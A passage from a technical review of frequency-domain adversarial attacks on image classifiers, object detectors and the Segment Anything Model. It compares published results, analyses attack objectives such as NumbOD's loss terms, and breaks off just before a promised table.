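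- On the four defences, it helped by a large margin. The winning denoiser gave no protection beyond that of the adversarially trained classifier behind it.

Low-frequency perturbations fooled the defended models about as often as the undefended one. The defences mainly protected against perturbations at higher frequencies.

A defence built on filtering works only while attackers use the frequencies that it removes. For example, a simple filter might replace each pixel in a row with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This removes a wave that repeats every 3 pixels, because each average covers one full cycle, but a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 98.7% of its strength. A stronger filter would remove the longer wave too, but also the shapes that the classifier needs.

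Adversarial training is not a filter, so its weakness at low frequencies needs another explanation. Sharma and colleagues left open whether robustness is inherently harder to achieve at those frequencies or whether the training had included too few low-frequency perturbations.

Their result did not extend to small images. On CIFAR-10, they attacked an adversarially trained classifier with a budget of 8/255. The white-box attack succeeded on 54.6% of images with all 32×32 frequencies available, on 46.4% with the lowest 16×16, and on 26.5% with the lowest 4×4. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to 32×32-pixel images having too few distinct frequencies.

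### The Fourier heat map

A filter-based defence could still make sense if ordinary networks were robust at low frequencies and failed only at high ones. The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues shows where a network fails. The procedure visits every frequency (i, j) in turn:

1. Build a wave U with that frequency. Its Fourier transform is zero except at (i, j) and at the mirrored position, which a real-valued image requires. Scale U so that its squared values add up to 1.
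2. For every test image and colour channel, choose a sign r of +1 or −1 at random and add r·v·U, where v is a fixed strength.
3. Run the classifier on the perturbed images and record its error rate.
4. Colour the point (i, j) of the map according to that error rate.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use noise with an L2 norm, v, of 4 on a 0–1 pixel scale. For one channel of 32×32 pixels, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.125, or about 32 grey levels. The map therefore measures the response to strong, simple noise, while an attacker computes a much weaker pattern for each image.

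The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier failed at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained classifier was far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. A classifier trained on images with random noise added showed the same pattern. When random noise was confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

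Yin and colleagues also ran PGD on two of these classifiers and took the Fourier transform of the resulting perturbations. Against the ordinary classifier, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, which gave them more high-frequency content than a natural image has. Against the adversarially trained classifier, they were mostly low-frequency and resembled natural images.

Filtering out one frequency band does little to help a network that fails in nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues concluded this about JPEG compression, and their conclusion fits what Guo and colleagues had found by attacking that defense.

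However, frequency content does not fully explain how robust a network is. Fog is a low-frequency corruption, so Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. Its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it had become more robust to low-frequency waves. They suspected that low-frequency corruptions are harder to train against because natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, so a network can more easily learn to ignore high-frequency information. How the waves line up may also matter, since this can differ between two changes with the same spectrum.

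### The case for high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied what a network learns from frequencies that people barely see. They split the Fourier transform of each CIFAR-10 image into a low part, containing the coefficients within a radius r of the lowest frequency, and a high part, containing the rest. In eight examples with r = 12, the classifier misclassified the low part, which looks almost like the original, but recognized the high part, which looks nearly blank to a person.

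Eight selected examples show that this can happen but not how often. The more systematic test was to train networks on one part only and then test them on complete images:

| Radius r | Trained on the low part: test accuracy | Trained on the high part: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All eight networks classified at least 93% of their own training images correctly, but on complete images, most of those trained on high frequencies did about as well as guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. Wang and colleagues inferred that associations between low frequencies and labels generalize better. However, the mismatch between training on faint edges and testing on full photographs may also have lowered accuracy. Yin and colleagues avoided that mismatch by filtering both the training and the test images, and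 their ImageNet classifiers reached more than 50% accuracy on high frequencies that were nearly invisible. High frequencies therefore carry usable information about the label, and an attacker can alter it without a person noticing.

If reliance on high frequencies caused adversarial vulnerability, suppressing those frequencies inside the network should reduce the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer kernels, which weaken high frequencies. They imitated this in an ordinary classifier, without further training, by multiplying each kernel weight's eight neighbours by a factor ρ and adding the results to the weight.

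Smoothing the kernels at ρ = 1 raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained classifier scored 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on unperturbed images. Smoothing therefore gave a small fraction of the protection and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images more. This is evidence against the idea that high frequencies explain most of the vulnerability, even on the dataset where that idea has the most support. Wang and colleagues noted that smooth kernels don't always make a network robust. They also ran their frequency split on an object detector.

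### The case that it depends on the dataset

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the field had drawn general conclusions from CIFAR-10 results. They made the same measurements on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, mostly with a ResNet-18 network.

Their attack, DCT-PGD, restricts every step to chosen frequencies. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, applies the discrete cosine transform, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero, transforms back and takes the sign:

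δ_f = α · sign( D⁻¹( D(∇ₓL) ⊙ M ) )

D is the transform, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and α is the step size. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the sign operation puts some energy back into the frequencies the mask removed, so the bands are not perfectly separate. They numbered 64 frequencies from low to high, as in the 8×8 blocks of JPEG, and attacked each in turn.

On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against an ordinary classifier and low-frequency attacks worked best against an adversarially trained one. Yin and colleagues had reported the same shift, and the adversarially trained network in their heat maps was also trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet and TinyImageNet showed no such reversal. Ordinary classifiers were already most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum. The pattern stayed the same when Maiya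 and colleagues used another network design, VGG-16, and when they shrank the larger images. The result with shrunken images counts against Sharma and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10, that its images are too small.

Maiya and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on each frequency band by training them on images with frequencies randomly deleted from one quarter of the spectrum. Deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on TinyImageNet and about 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

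When Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbations confined to low frequencies, the classifiers resisted low-frequency attacks well on all three datasets. Robustness at low frequencies is therefore achievable. Sharma and colleagues left open why the 2017 defences were weak, and the likelier explanation is that the defences were trained on too few low-frequency perturbations. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, giving low frequencies more weight in adversarial training generally increased robustness but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

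Maiya and colleagues presented this as a refutation of Yin and colleagues, but the two papers disagree less than that implies. Maiya and colleagues said the earlier paper had claimed that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't protect against them. Yin and colleagues had in fact reported that their fog-like noise made the classifier more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on real fog.

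"Dataset-dependent" is also a broad conclusion to draw from three datasets, two of which contain the same kind of photograph. The experiments show that results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to results on ImageNet, but they don't identify which property of a dataset determines the sensitive frequency band.

### Attacks on wavelet subbands

Attackers can also perturb wavelet coefficients. In *WaveTransform*, Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) split the image into four wavelet subbands (LL, LH, HL and HH) and shifted the coefficients of the chosen subbands by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. They then transformed the subbands back into an image and clipped every pixel to within 8/255 of the original. They repeated this process until the classifier erred, for up to 20 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

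The classifiers' accuracy after white-box attacks on different subbands was:

| Subbands attacked | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 87.88% | 75.29% |
| LL | 3.11% | 59.04% | 0.01% |
| LH | 7.10% | 78.51% | 0.01% |
| HL | 6.56% | 72.73% | 0.01% |
| HH | 13.77% | 80.56% | 0.54% |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03% | 70.04% | 0.01% |
| All four | 0.16% | 58.36% | 0.01% |

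Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and its classifier was a much shallower network than the other two. On all three datasets, HH was the least effective subband to attack alone. LL was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy was too close to zero to rank the other three subbands. On CIFAR-10, attacking the three higher subbands together lowered accuracy more than attacking LL, but it also gave the attacker three times as many coefficients to change.

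The subbands are only approximately separated, because each attack began with random noise in all four and clipping can move some of the change from one subband to another. Even so, perturbations aimed at any single subband broke the deeper classifiers, which agrees with the broad vulnerability in Yin and colleagues' heat map.

Perturbing wavelet coefficients was no stronger an attack than perturbing pixels. With all four subbands, the wavelet attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% on ImageNet. In the comparison by Anshumaan and colleagues, ordinary PGD reduced it to 0.06% and 0.01%. This is expected, since both attacks can reach the same perturbations.

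*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) used wavelets to hide the perturbation. The attack changes the features that a network extracts from an image so that they no longer resemble those of its class. A second term in the objective penalizes the distance between the original and perturbed images after both are rebuilt from their low-frequency components alone. This penalty is zero for a checkerboard change, which has no low-frequency (LL) component, and large for a uniform change, so the optimization moves the perturbation into edges and texture.

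This is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues did, because the goals were different. Guo and colleagues wanted to find a perturbation quickly and get it past filters, while the 2022 attack was designed to keep people from noticing the perturbation. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, describes experiments in which people were generally more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones. Visibility also depends on the size of the change. Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations at a budget of 16/255, but Maiya and colleagues, who used 4/255 on ImageNet, called theirs imperceptible.

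An attack that avoids low frequencies to stay hidden is therefore no evidence that networks are more vulnerable at high ones.

### What each side can still claim

Part of the dispute is about words. The papers draw the line between low and high in different places, as their settings show when one converts them to the length of the shortest wave that each counts as low:

| Experiment | Frequencies counted as low | Shortest wave, in pixels |
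|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, best band for random noise | lowest eighth along each axis | 16 |
| Guo and colleagues, NES attack | lowest half along each axis | 4 |
| Sharma and colleagues, ImageNet | lowest 128 of 299 along each axis | 4.7 |
| Anshumaan and colleagues | the LL subband | about 4 |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | within a radius of 12 | 2.7 |

Sharma and colleagues count a wave that repeats every 6 pixels as low-frequency, as do Guo and colleagues in their NES attack, but it lies outside the band that worked best for random noise. Tsuzuku and Sato's middle frequencies may therefore partly overlap with Sharma and colleagues' low ones. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet network fails at all but the lowest frequencies, while Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks fairly robust at the highest ones. These findings don't contradict each other, because Yin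 and colleagues' heat map covers only waves of about 7 pixels or longer.

Those who stress high frequencies can still argue that networks use detail people hardly see and that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are especially vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations, but not that removing high frequencies makes a network safe. There is good evidence that low-frequency perturbations are quicker to find by querying and get past many defences. However, the low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues had no advantage over unrestricted ones against ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

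Later reviews did not settle the matter. *It Is All About Data* cites several studies in which adversarial training left networks weak at low frequencies, but also one in which high frequencies dominated successful universal perturbations, which work on many images at once. Tsuzuku and Sato had found low and middle frequencies in the universal perturbations they examined. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still described the findings as contradictory, and cited work from 2023 in which attacking both low and high frequencies improved performance. That improvement doesn't show which band matters more, because an attacker who can use both has more options.

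The ImageNet results are probably the better guide for detectors, since street scenes and MS-COCO photographs resemble ImageNet images more than they do 32×32 thumbnails. They suggest that the most damage will occur at low and middle frequencies, not in HH. But detectors, unlike classifiers, must place the edges of boxes and find objects a few pixels wide, and fine detail may matter more for those tasks.

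## How detectors differ from classifiers when a frequency band is removed or perturbed

Wang and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 classifiers to argue that high frequencies matter, also tested an object detector on filtered images. They trained RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, on unfiltered MS-COCO images, and it reached an mAP of 35.6 on the 5,000 validation images. They then split each validation image into low and high frequencies at a radius of 128 in its Fourier transform. Without retraining, the detector scored 27.5 on only the low frequencies and 10.7 on only the high frequencies.

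RetinaNet kept 77% of its score without the high frequencies and 30% without the low ones. The filter also removed a larger share of the Fourier coefficients than the one for CIFAR-10. On a 640×480 photograph, a common size in MS-COCO, a radius of 128 keeps about 17% of the coefficients and removes horizontal waves shorter than 5 pixels. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 12 keeps 44%.

RetinaNet's average behaviour is the opposite of that in the eight selected CIFAR-10 examples, but it agrees with the more systematic test, in which classifiers trained on low frequencies did far better than those trained on high ones. However, RetinaNet was trained on complete images and tested on filtered ones, the reverse of the classifiers. A photograph without its low frequencies is mostly flat grey with faint outlines, so some of the fall to 10.7 probably comes from the images being unfamiliar rather than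 from a lack of information in them.

In 1,684 of the 5,000 images, RetinaNet recognized some objects better after the filter removed the high frequencies. Wang and colleagues saw no apparent reason for this in the images and took it as a sign that networks and people perceive images differently. Chance may explain part of it, since almost any change to an image raises some detection scores and lowers others. They report only a single mAP for each condition, which doesn't separate box errors from label errors.

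### Small objects

Wang and colleagues suggested that high frequencies may matter more in detection than in classification because they depict small objects. If a filter removes all waves shorter than 5 pixels, only about three cycles of the finest remaining detail fit across a pedestrian 16 pixels wide, compared with 40 across one 200 pixels wide. Blurred outlines also harm small boxes more, because the same displacement lowers their IoU further.

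*From Spatial to Spectral* (Rui, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of high-frequency energy in objects of different sizes, counting frequencies above a third of the maximum as high. It reports that high frequencies dominate tiny objects and fade quickly as the network shrinks and merges its feature maps.

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested newer, open-vocabulary detectors, which take the names of the objects to look for as text. They shrank COCO images by a factor of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and enlarged them to their original size, which amounts to low-pass filtering. Detection degraded less for objects of at least 96×96 pixels than for objects of 32×32 or less.

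Accuracy began to drop when images were shrunk by a factor of about 8. Shrinking by 4 already removes most waves shorter than 8 pixels, so these detectors seem to depend less on fine detail than RetinaNet, which lost 23% of its score to a milder cut. The newer models are mostly larger, and Pathak and colleagues found that larger models were more robust. The filters also differ, since a sharp cut in the Fourier transform leaves ripples beside every strong edge, and these may have lowered RetinaNet's score as much as the missing detail did.

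The detectors also lost more accuracy on COCO than on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 small datasets. At a factor of 16, they kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13 and roughly 30% on COCO. About 42% of COCO's objects measure 32×32 pixels or less, compared with 10% in ODinW-13. The number of objects per image may also contribute to the difference, because half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object and the detectors were more robust on images with few objects.

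In tests by Pathak and colleagues, the backbone affected a detector's robustness to distortion more than the rest of the detector did. GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and GLEE have different later stages, but when all three used the Swin-L transformer backbone, the shares of COCO accuracy they kept differed by at most 0.15 under any of the distortions. Within GLEE, the version with a convolutional ResNet backbone kept 50% of its mAP on pixelated images, while the largest transformer version kept 84%. Many backbones are first trained as image classifiers, so detectors may inherit much of their response to frequency from classification. ImageNet results would then be a better guide to detectors than the difference between classifier and detector outputs suggests. But the tests used pixelation, blur and turbulence, not perturbations computed to cause errors.

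### Removing a band and perturbing it

A filter test shows which frequencies a detector uses. An attacker needs to know which frequencies mislead it, and these may be different. Consider a linear unit that multiplies the strength of each band by a weight and adds the results. Natural images concentrate in the low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues measured, so let the low band be much stronger:

| | Low band | High band |
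|---|---|---|
| Strength in the image | 100 | 2 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Loss if a filter removes the band | 100 | 10 |
| Change if an attacker adds 8 to the band | 8 | 40 |

Removing the high band barely affects the unit, but perturbing that band does five times as much harm as perturbing the low band. With other weights, perturbing the low band would do more harm. An attacker therefore can't tell from RetinaNet's scores of 27.5 and 10.7 which band to perturb.

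*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) covers tests on small-image classifiers that remove frequency bands and tests that perturb them. Training on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images made classifiers less sensitive to high-frequency waves, and stronger filtering reduced this sensitivity further. This would not protect against a perturbation that also uses other frequencies.

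A perturbation can also change frequency band inside the network. For example, pixel changes of +8, −8, +8, −8 along a row have the highest possible frequency. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes them, but keeping only every second pixel turns them into +8, +8, a uniform change, which is an effect called aliasing. Detector backbones commonly shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, which compute an output only at every second position, and Rui and colleagues point out that networks rarely smooth the features first. A high-frequency perturbation in the image may therefore reach the deeper layers as a low-frequency one.

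### Whether boxes and labels need different bands

To place a box, a detector has to find the edges of an object, where brightness usually changes sharply. A sharp change contains waves of every frequency, and removing the high ones spreads it over several pixels. A label depends on shape and texture, and the overall shape is still visible after blurring. By this argument, an attacker should perturb high frequencies to move boxes and low frequencies to change labels.

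There are two reasons for doubt. First, a symmetric blur leaves the midpoint of an isolated edge in place, so a detector can still locate the edge unless there is noise or another edge close by. Second, some labels depend on fine detail. If a distant zebra has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the RetinaNet filter removes the stripes but leaves the outline, and the detector might draw the right box but label it "horse".

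Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing*, tested the idea while building PLUSNet, a version of Faster R-CNN for small objects. Its head, the part that produces the final boxes and labels, filters the features of each proposal and sends one band to a classification branch and another to a box branch. They trained the detector with all four assignments on SODA-D, a set of driving scenes whose labelled objects average 20 pixels across. AP here is the mean over classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

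| Classification branch | Box branch | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | High frequencies | 32.0 |
| High frequencies | High frequencies | 31.8 |
| Low frequencies | Low frequencies | 31.6 |
| High frequencies | Low frequencies | 31.4 |

The order of the results fits the theory, but the effects are tiny. Giving high frequencies to the box branch adds 0.4 points, and giving low frequencies to the classification branch adds 0.2. PLUSNet with an ordinary head scored 30.6, so even the "wrong" assignment of frequencies brought more than half of the new head's gain. This may be because the classification branch uses fully connected layers and the box branch uses convolutions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Classification and Localization for Object Detection*, had already found that this division of layers suits the two tasks, without any frequency filter.

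The two bands also overlap heavily, since the cut-offs in the best configuration appear to remove only the top 15% of the frequency range from the classification branch and the lowest 10% from the box branch. The filters act on feature maps, where aliasing may already have mixed the frequencies of the original image.

PLUSNet gives little support to the idea that the smallest objects depend most on this division. Reversing the bands lowered AP by 0.9 points on objects of up to 12 pixels and by 1.0 on those of 32 to 45 pixels. A separate PLUSNet module strengthens high frequencies in the feature maps. Adding it alone to the baseline raised overall AP from 28.9 to 30.0 but lowered AP on the smallest objects from 13.8 to 12.6. With the other modules also added, AP on those objects rose to 15.4. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the initial drop partly to a shortage of small training samples.

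Other designers have adopted the same division. The detection head designed by Rui and colleagues uses high-frequency energy to strengthen box predictions and does not change classification. In *Butter*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) amplify high frequencies between the backbone and the head to sharpen object boundaries, and damp low ones. They report a 1.8% gain in mAP50 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. These detectors differ from their baselines in several parts, so their overall accuracy is weak evidence about which frequencies box prediction and classification depend on.

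### A patch that has to survive shrinking

In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) attacked detectors with an adversarial patch designed to rely on low frequencies. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of an object. It has no perturbation budget, so the attacker can change the pixels under it by any amount, but can't change the rest of the image.

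They favoured low frequencies because patches shrink when applied. They optimized a patch of 950×950 pixels and pasted a reduced copy onto every person in the image. Reducing the patch to 50 pixels wide shrinks it by a factor of 19, so any wave shorter than 38 pixels in the original disappears or turns into a false pattern.

During training, a frequency module converts the patch into one brightness channel and two colour channels, takes the Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight and transforms the result back. The attack then shrinks and pastes the patch, runs the detector, and adjusts both the pixels and the weights. Its loss adds the detector's objectness scores to a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Neither term specifies a frequency band, but training should still push the weights towards low frequencies, because shrinking destroys high frequencies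 and the penalty discourages them.

The table gives the percentage of people that each detector missed, first with an earlier patch method from 2019 and then with the frequency module:

| Detector | Small people | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.03 → 87.21 | 92.52 → 96.41 | 96.98 → 96.75 | 91.18 → 93.68 |
| RetinaNet | 72.99 → 75.55 | 80.85 → 85.94 | 90.11 → 90.37 | 81.78 → 84.31 |
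| YOLOv4 | 53.34 → 57.12 | 56.14 → 62.15 | 70.53 → 70.43 | 61.44 → 63.57 |

Large people, whose patches shrink least, show almost no difference, as the explanation predicts. The gains for other sizes are 3 to 6 points. These percentages include people the detector would have missed anyway. YOLOv3 missed 17.83% with no patch and 21.76% with a random one. "Small" here means less than 30% of the image's height. In the 612-pixel images that Lei and colleagues used, a small person can be over 180 pixels tall, far above COCO's 32×32-pixel limit for small objects.

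The successful version used the frequency module for only the first seven training epochs. When the module stayed on throughout, the miss rate on YOLOv3 dropped to 88.02%, below that of the 2019 method. It dropped to 85.33% when the module worked on red, green and blue instead of brightness and colour. Lei and colleagues think the module suppressed too much of the spectrum late in training.

They also saved the patches as JPEGs, which reduced the miss rate from 93.68% to 88.03% with the new method and from 91.18% to 83.55% with the old one. The new patch's four JPEG results, overall and by size, match those of the version with the module always on to within 0.01, so they may be a copying error and the comparison needs checking.

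A low-frequency patch has an advantage because it loses less when it shrinks, but this is weak evidence of which frequencies the detector itself is most sensitive to. A whole-image perturbation with a budget of 8, computed at the detector's input size, doesn't shrink before it reaches the network.

### A Fourier heat map for detectors

Nobody appears to have published a Fourier heat map for a detector, although it would answer the question more directly than any of these experiments. The procedure that Yin and colleagues used for classifiers adds one wave at a time and records the error rate. It could be adapted as follows:

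1. Bring all test images to the same size. Otherwise the frequency (i, j) corresponds to different wavelengths in different images.
2. Choose the wave's strength per pixel. The L2 norm of 4 used on CIFAR-10 would give a root-mean-square change of less than 2 grey levels in a 640×480 image. For a change of 8 levels, the norm has to be about 17.4.
3. Add the wave as for a classifier and run the detector.
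4. Score localization and classification separately, as Winter and colleagues do with APloc (average precision with all classes merged) and CSR (the share of objects both found and correctly labelled).
5. Draw one map for the drop in each score, preferably for small and large objects separately.

If CSR falls at some frequency while APloc stays steady, the wave is changing the predicted labels. A fall in both is harder to interpret, because CSR also counts a missed object as a failure. Single-class datasets avoid this problem because the detector can't confuse one class with another. Ulev, Lengyel and Pintea (2021) used a single-class dataset of wheat head photographs to compare a detector's performance on original and frequency-filtered images.

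A complete map would take some 770 million runs of the detector, because an image of 640×480 pixels has about 154,000 distinct waves and each would have to be tried on 5,000 images. A coarse map with 200 waves and 500 images would take 100,000 runs.

Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) defines a measure for any differentiable model. One takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, computes its Fourier transform G, and finds the share of its power in each ring of frequencies at distance k from the centre:

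Pₖ = Σ |G(f)|² over the ring k, divided by Σ |G(f)|² over all frequencies

For a detector, one could compute Pₖ once from the localization loss and once from the classification loss. If boxes are more sensitive to fine detail than labels are, the localization loss should have more of its power in the outer rings. This takes two gradients per image instead of a run for every wave. However, a gradient describes only the response to very small changes, and the response to a change of 8 grey levels can be different. Running PGD against each loss separately, one band at a time, would measure the response to actual attacks.

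## NumbOD: one objective for boxes, labels and frequency content

NumbOD's frequency term first appeared in an attack on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta published in 2023. A segmentation model marks an object's pixels instead of drawing a box around it, and SAM does this for any object that a user indicates with a prompt, such as a point or a rough box. It computes one value per pixel, positive on the object and negative on the background, and gives no class label.

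Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, computed a universal perturbation against SAM, a single δ meant to work on any image and any prompt. Most of them also wrote the NumbOD paper. For each training image, they ran SAM with ten random prompts and merged the resulting masks. DarkSAM's spatial term pushes SAM's values towards −1 on the object pixels and towards +1 on the background pixels, which swaps the two. Its frequency term is

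J_fa = MSE(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) − μ · MSE(ψ(x), ψ(x + δ))

MSE is the mean squared difference, φ(x) is the image rebuilt from its LL subband alone, and ψ(x) is the image rebuilt from its HH subband alone. The attacker minimizes the spatial term plus λ·J_fa, so δ tends to change LL little and HH a lot.

DarkSAM nearly disabled SAM with a perturbation δ computed from only 100 images, under a budget of 10/255, and tested on 2,000 others. On MS-COCO, the attack reduced the mean IoU between SAM's masks and the true ones from 62.79 to 1.16 with point prompts and from 79.00 to 2.97 with box prompts. A perturbation computed on Cityscapes street scenes was less effective on MS-COCO, leaving a mean IoU of 22.23 with point prompts.

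The frequency term's contribution is less certain. Zhou, Song and colleagues removed each half of the spatial and frequency terms in turn and report that every reduced version was weaker. They also report that the frequency term improved transfer to images from other datasets. But they set λ to 0.1 and μ to 0.01, which makes the term very small. On a 0–1 pixel scale, a perturbation within the budget has a mean square of at most (10/255)², or 0.0015, and leaving out subbands can't increase it. The LL penalty therefore adds at most 0.00015 to the objective, and the HH reward subtracts at most 0.0000015. The spatial term starts above 1 because every pixel's value begins with the opposite sign to its target.

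### Choosing which boxes to attack

NumbOD applies the same pairing to detectors, but computes a new δ for each image. The attacker minimizes

J = J_loc + 100 · J_cls + J_lfc − J_hfc

J_loc acts on the positions of boxes and J_cls on their labels. J_lfc measures the change in LL and J_hfc the change in HH. Zhou and colleagues assume white-box access to the detector and use the true boxes and labels of each image.

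For the location loss J_loc, the attacker selects the k candidate boxes that overlap each true object most, as measured by IoU. For the classification loss J_cls, the attacker selects the k candidates with the highest IoU among those that the detector labels correctly. Suppose four candidates lie on a dog, with IoUs of 0.92, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and the detector labels the third one "cat" and the others "dog". With k = 3, the location loss uses the first three candidates, and the classification loss uses the first, second and fourth.

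Zhou and colleagues present this selection as a way to make the attack more efficient, but they report no running times. The selection probably saves little computation, because finding the gradient with respect to the pixels requires a full forward and backward pass through the backbone, whether the loss covers ten boxes or a thousand.

If the attack suppresses only the best k candidates on a car, the detector could report the next one instead. DAG attacks about 3,000 proposals per image for a similar reason. But neighbouring candidates depend on much the same image features, so suppressing some of them probably weakens the others too. How well this works should depend on k, for which Zhou and colleagues give no value, and on whether the attacker repeats the selection as the boxes move.

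### Pulling boxes to the corner

The location loss compares each selected box with a target box that the attacker chooses:

J_loc = (1/N) · Σ SmoothL1(Bₙ, Bₙᵗ)

Bₙ holds the coordinates of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners, N is the number of selected boxes, and every coordinate of the target Bₙᵗ is zero. The attack therefore pushes both corners towards (0, 0), the top-left corner of the image. A box that reached the target would have no area and an IoU of zero with every other box. Zhou and colleagues chose this point because most objects lie near the middle of a photograph.

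A small shift can be enough to make a box count as wrong. Suppose a pedestrian's box runs from (200, 150) to (320, 390) in pixels. All four coordinates are far enough from zero that SmoothL1 pulls them toward it equally, so the box tends to slide up and to the left. If it moves 30 pixels in each direction, the old and new boxes share 90×210 = 18,900 pixels and together cover 38,700. Their IoU is 0.49, so the box no longer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5.

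SmoothL1's capped slope improves on R-AP's shape loss, whose gradient can outweigh that of the other loss. A fixed target also pushes all the selected boxes in a common direction, whereas maximizing the distance from the true position could push two neighbouring candidates in opposite directions. But if an object is in the top-left corner, its box is already close to the target, so the loss can do little except shrink it.

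The size of J_loc relative to the other losses depends on the unit of the coordinates. For the pedestrian's box, SmoothL1 averages 264.5 over the four coordinates in pixels. Some detectors instead express coordinates as fractions of the image's width and height, which would make the average 0.14 in a 640×480 image. The published formula is the same, but the location loss would then be almost irrelevant beside a classification loss multiplied by 100.

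### Turning objects into background

The classification loss lowers the probability of the true class and raises that of the background:

J_cls = (1/N) · Σ [ log cₙ(true class) − log cₙ ]

If the detector gives a dog box a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for the background, the box contributes log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. If the attack reduces "dog" to 0.01 and raises the background to 0.98, the contribution falls to −4.58. Multiplied by 100, this change lowers the objective by about 750.

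The loss is simpler than it looks for detectors that compute these probabilities with a softmax. A softmax turns each class's raw score z into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Both logarithms contain that same sum, so it cancels:

log c(true class) − log c = z(true class) − z

This is DAG's loss with the background as the wrong class for every box. DAG chooses wrong classes at random, which leaves objects detected but mislabeled, whereas a box assigned to the background disappears from the output. Unlike DAG, NumbOD also keeps pushing a box toward the background class after the detector has dropped it.

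Many one-stage detectors have no background class. They score each class separately and miss an object when all its scores are low. To apply J_cls to them, an attacker has to replace the background probability, for example with one minus the highest class score. Zhou and colleagues tested several such detectors but don't explain what they substituted.

### What the frequency term responds to

Zhou and colleagues wanted the frequency term to move the perturbation into high frequencies and direct it at important objects. A short derivation, which their paper doesn't contain, shows that the formula can do only the first.

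With L and H as the matrices of the low-pass and high-pass wavelet filters, NumbOD's two reconstructions are

φ(x) = Lᵀ(L x Lᵀ)L and ψ(x) = Hᵀ(H x Hᵀ)H

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* had already used φ in 2022 to penalize low-frequency change. Both operations only multiply the image by fixed matrices, so they are linear, and φ(x + δ) = φ(x) + φ(δ). The frequency term compares φ(x + δ) with φ(x) through SmoothL1, which depends only on the difference between them. That difference is φ(δ). The same holds for ψ, so

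J_lfc − J_hfc = SmoothL1(φ(δ)) − SmoothL1(ψ(δ))

The term no longer depends on the image x, so a given δ produces the same value on a photograph of a zebra as on one of an empty beach. A checkerboard in the sky also contributes as much to the term as one on the zebra's stripes. The only exception is clipping. Where a pixel is already close to black or white, the attacker can't add the full change, so the effective δ depends slightly on the image.

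Any bias toward objects must therefore come from J_loc and J_cls, whose gradients tend to be larger at pixels that affect the selected boxes. Weighting each block's HH change by the texture already there could make the frequency term take account of the image, but NumbOD's formula does not do this.

This independence suits DarkSAM better, because a universal perturbation has to work on every image, wherever the objects are. The frequency term also pushes δ in the same direction for all training images, while the spatial gradients from different images partly cancel. This may explain how such a small term could improve transfer between datasets, if it did.

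With the Haar wavelet, one can work out the term for a single 2×2 block with changes a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower. Rebuilding the block from LL alone gives all four pixels the block's average. Rebuilding it from HH alone gives a checkerboard of strength (a − b − c + d)/4. The table shows the result for four perturbations at the full budget, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale and SmoothL1 averaged over the pixels:

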